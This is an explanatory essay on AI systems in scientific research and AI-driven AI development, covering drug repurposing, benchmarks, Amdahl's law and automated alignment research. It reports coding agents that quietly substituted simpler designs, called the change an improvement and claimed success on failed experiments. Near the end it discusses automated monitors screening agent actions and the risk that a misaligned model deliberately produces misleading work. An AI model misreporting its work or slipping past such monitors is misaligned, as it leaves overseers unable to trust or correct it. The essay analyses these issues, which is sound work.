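Most hypotheses need more than one round of testing. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*) describe Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that analyses the results of an experiment and suggests the next one. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, which Ghareeb (2026, *Robin*) calls a leading cause of irreversible sight loss.

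Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells engulf and clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. One was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma and which nobody had proposed for this disease, according to laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*. Ripasudil made the cells engulf more. Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that Robin's analysis pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible mechanism or target, and that the project also found a second promising drug, KL001.

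Robin produced the hypotheses and analyzed the data. Human researchers had chosen the disease, and *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* notes that they also carried out the experiments. Nature Asia describes both Robin and Co-Scientist as tools for assisting researchers, not replacing them.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses from both systems "largely straightforward", since most are predictions that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. That seems fair, because testing an existing drug on cells is a known method, and any eye researcher could have tried ripasudil. The field lacked attention, or someone who had read about both glaucoma drugs and retinal waste. So ripasudil is another small piece of evidence against Nielsen's "always", and we can learn little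 from it about what AI can do when the known methods have failed.

Companies now make larger claims. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* observes that AI companies present such systems as discoverers rather than tools like microscopes, and that critics think this misrepresents how scientists and their tools produce knowledge together. With Robin, at least, it would be hard to give all the credit to either the scientists or the system.

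### An hour of correction and a surprising idea

A more adventurous proposal concerned MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Decades of attempts to attack it have failed. Infobae retells the case from a *Nature* feature of 24 September 2026. One evening in July, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC. By morning it had read more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected all but one.

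The remaining strategy concerned clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene. The head of Pertl's laboratory had co-founded a company that tries to dissolve such clusters. Co-Scientist proposed the opposite, sticking them together until the cell can no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it.

Before the system read any papers, Pertl and Overholt had spent nearly an hour correcting it. It had mistaken the clusters for the drug, when they were the target, and had assumed that they always switch genes on, though some switch them off. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. Choosing five drugs from a list of 30 also takes expertise, but here people had to supply a correct description of the problem, which is much of what critics said Simon's group had supplied to BACON.

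Weeks later Pertl repeated the request but specified the time and budget of a doctoral project, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. Infobae concludes that the idea was attractive only until someone asked what it would cost to test. That may be right, but such systems can answer the same request differently, so one repeat can't separate the effect of the budget from chance.

This proposal is closer to what Nielsen has in mind than the drug lists are. Scientists had been stuck on MYC for decades, and the proposal goes against the direction the laboratory was taking. It is also a simple reversal of an existing idea, and only an experiment can show whether it is good.

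Even a good idea needs a workable experiment. The computational biologist Ross King told *Nature* that the laboratory protocols AI writes are usually not very good and more like recipes. One reason, Bisht and colleagues suggest, is that laboratories rarely write down which published protocols need adjusting, or which chemicals behave differently from one supplier to another, so a model can't learn these things by reading. Polanyi said people have this sort of knowledge but can't fully put it into words.

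### When nobody supplies the method

Pertl's request left Co-Scientist free to choose its approach, but one case can't show how well AI systems choose approaches in general. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 60 research tasks from 11 fields, including physics, biology and robotics. Agents received each task in several versions, with the same data, goal and scoring but progressively less guidance.

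In one task, agents had to model a system that changes over space and time. The fullest version of the task gave the equation, the numerical method and the steps for solving it. The second gave only the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gave just the data and the goal, and the fourth added irrelevant information. The table shows the average scores of all 18 AI systems and those of two of the best.

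| Guidance | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (highest effort) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| Neither | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| Neither, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

The average system's score fell by about 22 points when the procedure was withheld, and by only about 2.5 more when the method was withheld as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without the method, though the difference is within its normal run-to-run variation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method.

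The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, because a system that can't carry out a method gains little from learning its name. If agents became better at carrying out methods, the choice of method might matter more.

These results suggest that a method can be hard to automate even after a field has established it. Even with full instructions, the average score was only about 51, and a scientist who knows which method to use still has a great deal to work out. Polanyi similarly argued that applying rules takes skill.

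*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes six agents set up to produce machine-learning papers from start to finish. The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of existing papers. Trehan and Chopra chose four ideas to pursue after consulting researchers who had written the original papers. Three of the four attempts failed.

One of these was supposed to combine a model that learns to predict its surroundings with a method for planning ahead. The program hit its time limits after only 1% of its training. The coding agent then replaced the planned design with a simpler, more standard one, and described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. Agents also installed outdated software despite instructions to look for the newest version, and reported success when an experiment had plainly failed.

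The fourth attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper found that a technique for detecting false statements by language models was unreliable for detecting attempts to get round the models' safeguards. AI did most of the work, but people stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft.

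Drift is a particular problem when AI is meant to get past a sticking point. When the new approach became difficult, the agent went back to a familiar one, which doesn't help when familiar approaches have failed. Two mathematicians quoted by Trehan and Chopra saw something similar when they used GPT-5 Pro on Erdős problems. They found the model too confident "in the power of existing methods", which didn't surprise them, because mathematicians seldom publish why an obvious strategy fails.

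But all these models date from 2025. In October 2026 a newer OpenAI model produced hundreds of results on open mathematical problems, so overconfidence in existing methods evidently hasn't stopped later models from making progress, at least in mathematics.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report a much more favourable result in *TasteVal*. They wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code, so they created eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or training a model to predict people's preferences. A model or a human expert chooses an experiment and describes it in general terms. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The model or expert then chooses the next experiment, and this continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single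 AI chip or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best attempt on each. Their main measure is

expert's computing time / model's computing time

where both are the time needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, at about one-thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end is above the expert level. The comparison with the best expert on each task also favours people. On the other hand, the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design their experiments, as many researchers now would.

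The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results have improved more slowly. To measure these, Jaffe and Sherburn used

(model's score − basic score) / (expert's score − basic score)

where the basic score comes from a deliberately simple first attempt. On this measure a model that matches the best expert gets a 1. The leading models' figure doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the quality of the result they end with has risen at the old pace.

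Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal doesn't test this because they chose the problems in advance. They designed the problems to give quick feedback. Patel had asked whether taste could guide research without quick feedback, which would be harder to test.

### Why the results point in different directions

Three differences between the benchmarks may help explain why models beat experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal but lose so much ground in ASI-Bench when nobody gives them a procedure. In TasteVal, a separate agent largely handles turning a plan into a procedure, for both experts and models, so the benchmark leaves out the step on which ASI-Bench found the largest loss. A chooser in TasteVal also sees a score after each submission, so it can recover from a bad decision. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best system in the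 ASI-Bench results, is older than the best models in TasteVal.

The amount of help also varied, as did how far researchers already had a method that worked.

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI chose | Did a known method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | The disease, a list of drugs, the final selection | Promising drugs | Yes |
| Robin | The disease and the laboratory work | A strategy, drugs and a follow-up | Yes |
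| Co-Scientist on MYC | A corrected description of the problem | A strategy | None that had worked |
| ASI-Bench with least guidance | Data, a goal and a scoring rule | The method and all the steps | Yes, a reference solution |
| The four research attempts | Source papers and a choice among ideas | Hypotheses and experiments | In part |
| TasteVal | A problem, a scoring rule and a coding agent | Each experiment | In part |

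Low scores on ASI-Bench and the three failed papers are evidence of how skilled AI systems are now. Every ASI-Bench task had already been solved, so an agent that fails one has failed to apply known methods. Nielsen's claim is about problems where no known method works, so even a perfect score would not refute it. These failures are also a poor basis for predicting what AI will never do, because its skill can improve within months.

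TasteVal has some bearing on the claim because it excluded any problem that someone could do well on just by copying a solution to a similar one. A model therefore had to learn from its own trials, as researchers must when their methods fail. But human experts could make good progress on every task with the ordinary skills of their field, so none of the tasks was a sticking point in Nielsen's sense.

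MYC is the only problem in the table on which the field had clearly been stuck. A laboratory equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis would require an AI system's idea to work in experiments on such a problem, after standard approaches had failed for years. Nothing described here qualifies yet. Reaching that point would take longer than in mathematics even if the idea already existed, partly because laboratories can run only so many experiments.

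### Abandoning an idea and choosing a problem

Someone has to notice that the old method has failed before researchers look for a new one. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, who put language models in simulated research settings. The models could extend known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to drop a hypothesis.

Bisht and colleagues think that published papers teach models to behave this way. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that, according to an accepted theorem, no regularly repeating structure could produce. He had found a quasicrystal, which is ordered but never repeats exactly, and he later won a Nobel Prize for it. They argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed his observation. They may be right, but many crystallographers who had learned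 from the same literature were hostile to it for years, which suggests that models could share a human weakness.

In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on records of chemical reactions, including unpublished failures. It then predicted the conditions for making new compounds of a certain type better than experienced chemists did. Laboratories have many such records, so training models on them may be a simple way to fill at least part of the gap left by failures missing from the published literature.

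Choosing a problem is harder to teach. Bisht and colleagues point out that existing software can generate materials to meet almost any requirement, but someone has to decide whether a better battery mainly needs a material that conducts well or one that factories can make cheaply. They also worry that AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement with a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the better proposal in each pair. Experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

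The researchers rating the proposals initially agreed only 53% of the time. To get usable answers, the team had them discuss their scores and kept the ones they felt confident about. This makes the test cleaner, but it favours proposals that experts can agree on. Kuhn thought new theories need reasonable people to disagree about them at first, and a model trained only on settled comparisons would get little practice at judging such theories.

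## How much automation speeds science when some steps resist it

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks. The researchers spend 90 of them reading, planning, writing code and analysing data, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 weeks, but the cells still take 10 weeks to grow. The project now takes 10.9 weeks, so it is about nine times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 10 weeks, so it could never be more than ten times faster.

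### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
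| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A system that is ten times faster at 99% of the work speeds up research as much as one that is 100 times faster at 90% of it. Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters more than further gains in speed.

The formula assumes that researchers still need the slow step, and as often as before. If better planning halves the number of cell experiments, the project takes 5.9 weeks and is 17 times faster. If a simulation can replace the cell experiments, they no longer limit the speedup. AlphaFold did something like this for biologists who can use a predicted protein shape instead of measuring it. A laboratory with enough incubators could also run twenty projects at once. Each would still take 10.9 weeks, but the laboratory would finish many more projects in the same time.

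### When the weakest step governs growth

Economists ask what happens in the long run, as some tasks keep getting cheaper and others don't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined tasks with a formula of this kind:

*Y* = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *X*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

where *Y* is total output, *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of task *i* gets done and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. When *ρ* is negative, doing more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another, and growth eventually depends on the essential tasks that improve most slowly. With *ρ* at −1, the formula is Amdahl's law.

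Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026, in *AI in Science*) report two newer results of this type. Charles Jones calculates that even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, since 1 / (1 − 1/3) is 1.5. Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation eventually speeds up growth, but slowly. Output is 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above after 40.

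Both results depend on *ρ* being negative and on some tasks staying with people. Aghion and his co-authors showed that if machines take over every task in producing ideas, growth can accelerate without limit. Nobody has measured *ρ* for scientific research, and economists' disagreement about AI and growth is partly about its value.

### AI as guided search

Agrawal and colleagues have a different model for science. A research team generates a question, then an idea, then specific designs, and then tests them. Productivity is the product of four terms, one for each stage:

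*ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*

Their main example is a search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If *γ* is the chance that a suggested molecule works and *δ* is the number of molecules a scientist can test per unit of time, the search takes 1/(*γδ*) on average. If one suggestion in 10,000 works and the laboratory tests 20 a week, the search takes about 500 weeks. If an AI model improves the suggestions so that one in 100 works, the tests are no faster but the search takes about five weeks.

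Doubling any term in this model doubles the product, but *γ* is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the team always needs at least one test. If that test is a five-year clinical trial, the search will take at least five years. Better guesses therefore help most in fields where researchers now make many wrong ones. Once the guesses are good, Amdahl's ceiling limits the speedup again.

This kind of search needs a clear goal and plenty of data, which is why Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most with designs. They think questions and ideas will still need human judgement for perhaps ten years. In one of their examples, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan wanted to know which features of defendants' faces influence judges' decisions on pre-trial detention. Their algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely. Before anyone could test the pattern it had found,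 people had to compare the pictures and put the differences into words. The differences were in how well groomed the defendants were and how full their faces were.

The ten-year figure is an assumption, and some of the paper's own evidence counts against it. The paper describes visual puzzles in which people infer a rule from two or three examples, which the economists consider typical of the judgement they have in mind. Leading models solved about 9% of the puzzles in early 2024, and one system solved 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder set, the best score rose from a few per cent in 2025 to 54.2% in January 2026, compared with about 60% for an individual person.

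### From writing code to having ideas

The step that limits a project can change. Nielsen's programmer friends once lacked time to write code, but now they lack good designs. He told Patel that they used to think of plenty of ideas while building a prototype. They also have no quick test of whether a design is interesting.

Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup here because thinking and coding happened at the same time. When steps overlap, the project takes as long as the slowest step. A programmer who has one good idea every three weeks will still build only one good prototype every three weeks, however quickly the code is written.

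Larger samples show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else changed.

Some of the extra code may also be worth little. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. Much of the extra code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may also produce code mainly because it is fun. For such reasons, an earlier METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers tried to measure how much more value they created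 with AI, rather than how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would have taken days by hand, but they would never have spent those days on it without AI.

### From having ideas to checking them

Ideas are also becoming easier to generate in most of science. Tao told Patel that AI has "driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication. Journals report a flood of AI-generated submissions. Tao said scientists can usually agree on the merits of one paper within a few years, but that this process won't work for a thousand new theories a day.

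When ideas become easier to produce, acceptance by referees also becomes a less reliable sign that an idea is good if a smaller share of the ideas are good. Suppose referees accept 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. If 100 ideas in every 1,000 are good, the referees accept 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so two-thirds of what they accept is good. If only 10 in 1,000 are good, they accept 9 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so the good share of what they accept falls to 15%, even though they are as careful as before.

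DeBardeleben calls this shift a "scarcity inversion". He argues that when reasoning is plentiful, selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice become scarce. He imagines agents proposing 10,000 compositions for a material that has to survive extreme conditions. Simulations cut the list to 40, a research programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for two. With a hundred times as many proposals, there would still be room to test only two, though those two might be better.

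In this example, agents choose what to simulate, and people then choose what to make. The second choice deserves more care because lost laboratory time is harder to recover than lost computing time. A model can write a detailed answer in seconds, but the measurements to support it take weeks. Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence justifies building something and accept responsibility if it fails. DeBardeleben argues that an institution can't hand this responsibility to an agent because it can't hold an agent to account. He works at Los Alamos, one of the American national laboratories that would matter more if he is right, but his argument doesn't depend on where he works.

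DeBardeleben's contrasting case is a table of the largest known networks under two limits, how many links each point may have and how many steps apart any two points may be. In 2026, up to 7 October, people replaced records in the table 192 times, changing 80 of its 126 entries. Researchers can find and check such networks entirely by computer, so no laboratory work slows them down. DeBardeleben notes that the data for earlier years are incomplete, and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the changes.

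### Whether cheap researchers loosen every limit

Selecting and checking are largely reasoning too, so capable agents should also reduce the work they take. DeBardeleben raises this objection and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution.

He is right about any particular measurement, but that leaves open how many new measurements a discovery needs. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's motion for 56 years when Einstein explained it. With enough cheap researchers, a field could go back through its old data, look for the experiment that would rule out the most theories, and design better instruments. Each reduces the share of the work that has to wait.

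Software companies have already tried to loosen one new limit in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change. A test on old code found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

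Anthropic accepts that even a self-improving system can't learn early what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. Cheap automated researchers would probably ease most limits in science, but they would help least with questions about what happens over a long time. Nobody can find out in one year whether a treatment is safe for twenty years, unless some early sign reliably predicts it.

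### AI research done by AI

AI research has few delays of that kind because its experiments run on computers, and many give a score within hours. Automation should therefore go furthest there, and the results also improve the AI systems that do the research. If an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help, the successor could do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

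Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes "leads" as level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), meaning that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

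If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside estimate, concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The two estimates are compatible because AI also helps with most of the other work. If it helps with 90% of all the work, that part needs to go only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall speed.

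METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because the tasks in it are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't fully examine the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

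Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, they would be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments.

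### Compute, experiments or ideas

In its July note, METR guesses that research at Anthropic would go twice as fast overall if its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. At least two formulas fit that guess. The first is Amdahl's law, with researchers' work taking 70% of the time and waiting for experiments, which doesn't get faster, taking 30%. In the second formula, extra research labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, and the overall speedup is the factor by which researchers' productivity rises, raised to the power 0.55.

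| Researchers' speed-up | Overall, if the wait is fixed | Overall, if labour can make up for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 46 |

The two columns agree at a doubling, so the evidence so far can't show which formula is right. If the first is right, computing power soon limits self-improvement, which could go much further under the second. Very productive researchers might, for instance, learn more from each experiment or find ways to run it on a smaller model.

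Steps that resist automation also limit how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and each model halves the time needed to develop the next. The times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never reaches 24 months. If three of the 12 months are a training run that nobody can shorten, and only the remaining time halves, the times are 12, 7.5, 5.3 and 4.1 months, and no generation takes less than three. Each generation may also be harder to improve than the last, as happened with chips.

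METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public report.

Others think the limit will be ideas. Anthropic replies that AI research seldom advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Anthropic says Claude does well. Nielsen could accept this, because it describes a field whose known methods still work. In one of Anthropic's own scenarios, those methods stop working and progress stalls until somebody finds a replacement for the transformer.

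Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 points where a researcher had made a wrong choice. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, compared Claude's suggested next step with the researcher's. It rated Claude's step better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's step better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes than for replacing good judgement.

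A second test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So far, 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. The speedrun's organiser thought many of their ideas weren't very original. These are older models, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since beaten experts in TasteVal, so the test probably understates what current models can do.

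Forecasts differ widely. Zvi writes that if the doubling trend in METR's report continues, full self-improvement could be less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, responds with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, where the tasks models complete reliably are much shorter than such forecasts imply. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can grade them. METR gives a similar warning about its own index, so the trend is better evidence about well-specified tasks than about AI research as a whole.

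### Automating alignment research

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research, alignment research has to keep pace, and the obvious way is to automate much of it too.

The best evidence that it can comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as

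(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents designed every experiment.

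Other alignment problems could be set up the same way. For example, researchers can train a fault into a small model and reward agents for finding it. Work on such problems could go about as fast as any other AI research.

But the agents could improve their score only because somebody already had the correct answers. The method is meant for systems more capable than their supervisors, when nobody will have the answers. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Deliberate faults have a similar weakness, because accidental faults may look different.

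Relying on AI researchers is also riskier here than in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it. Agents have reported success after experiments that plainly failed, and a model with aims of its own might produce misleading work on purpose. Anthropic warns that misalignment is rare now but could compound as models build their successors. If each new generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault after 20 generations is 33%.

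People can check only a small part of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that people see about 50 of them. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses many bad actions.

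AI can still do much of the coding and analysis in alignment research, even if people have to judge the results. But other AI research may speed up more. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in capabilities research 100 times faster, but only 50% of the work in alignment research, because the rest needs slow human judgement. Capabilities research would then go about nine times as fast, and alignment research only about twice as fast. These percentages are invented, but alignment research would speed up less whenever a larger share of its work can't be checked quickly.

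One response is to slow down the faster side. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development so that alignment research can keep up, and said it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR estimated that in October Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice their earlier rate.
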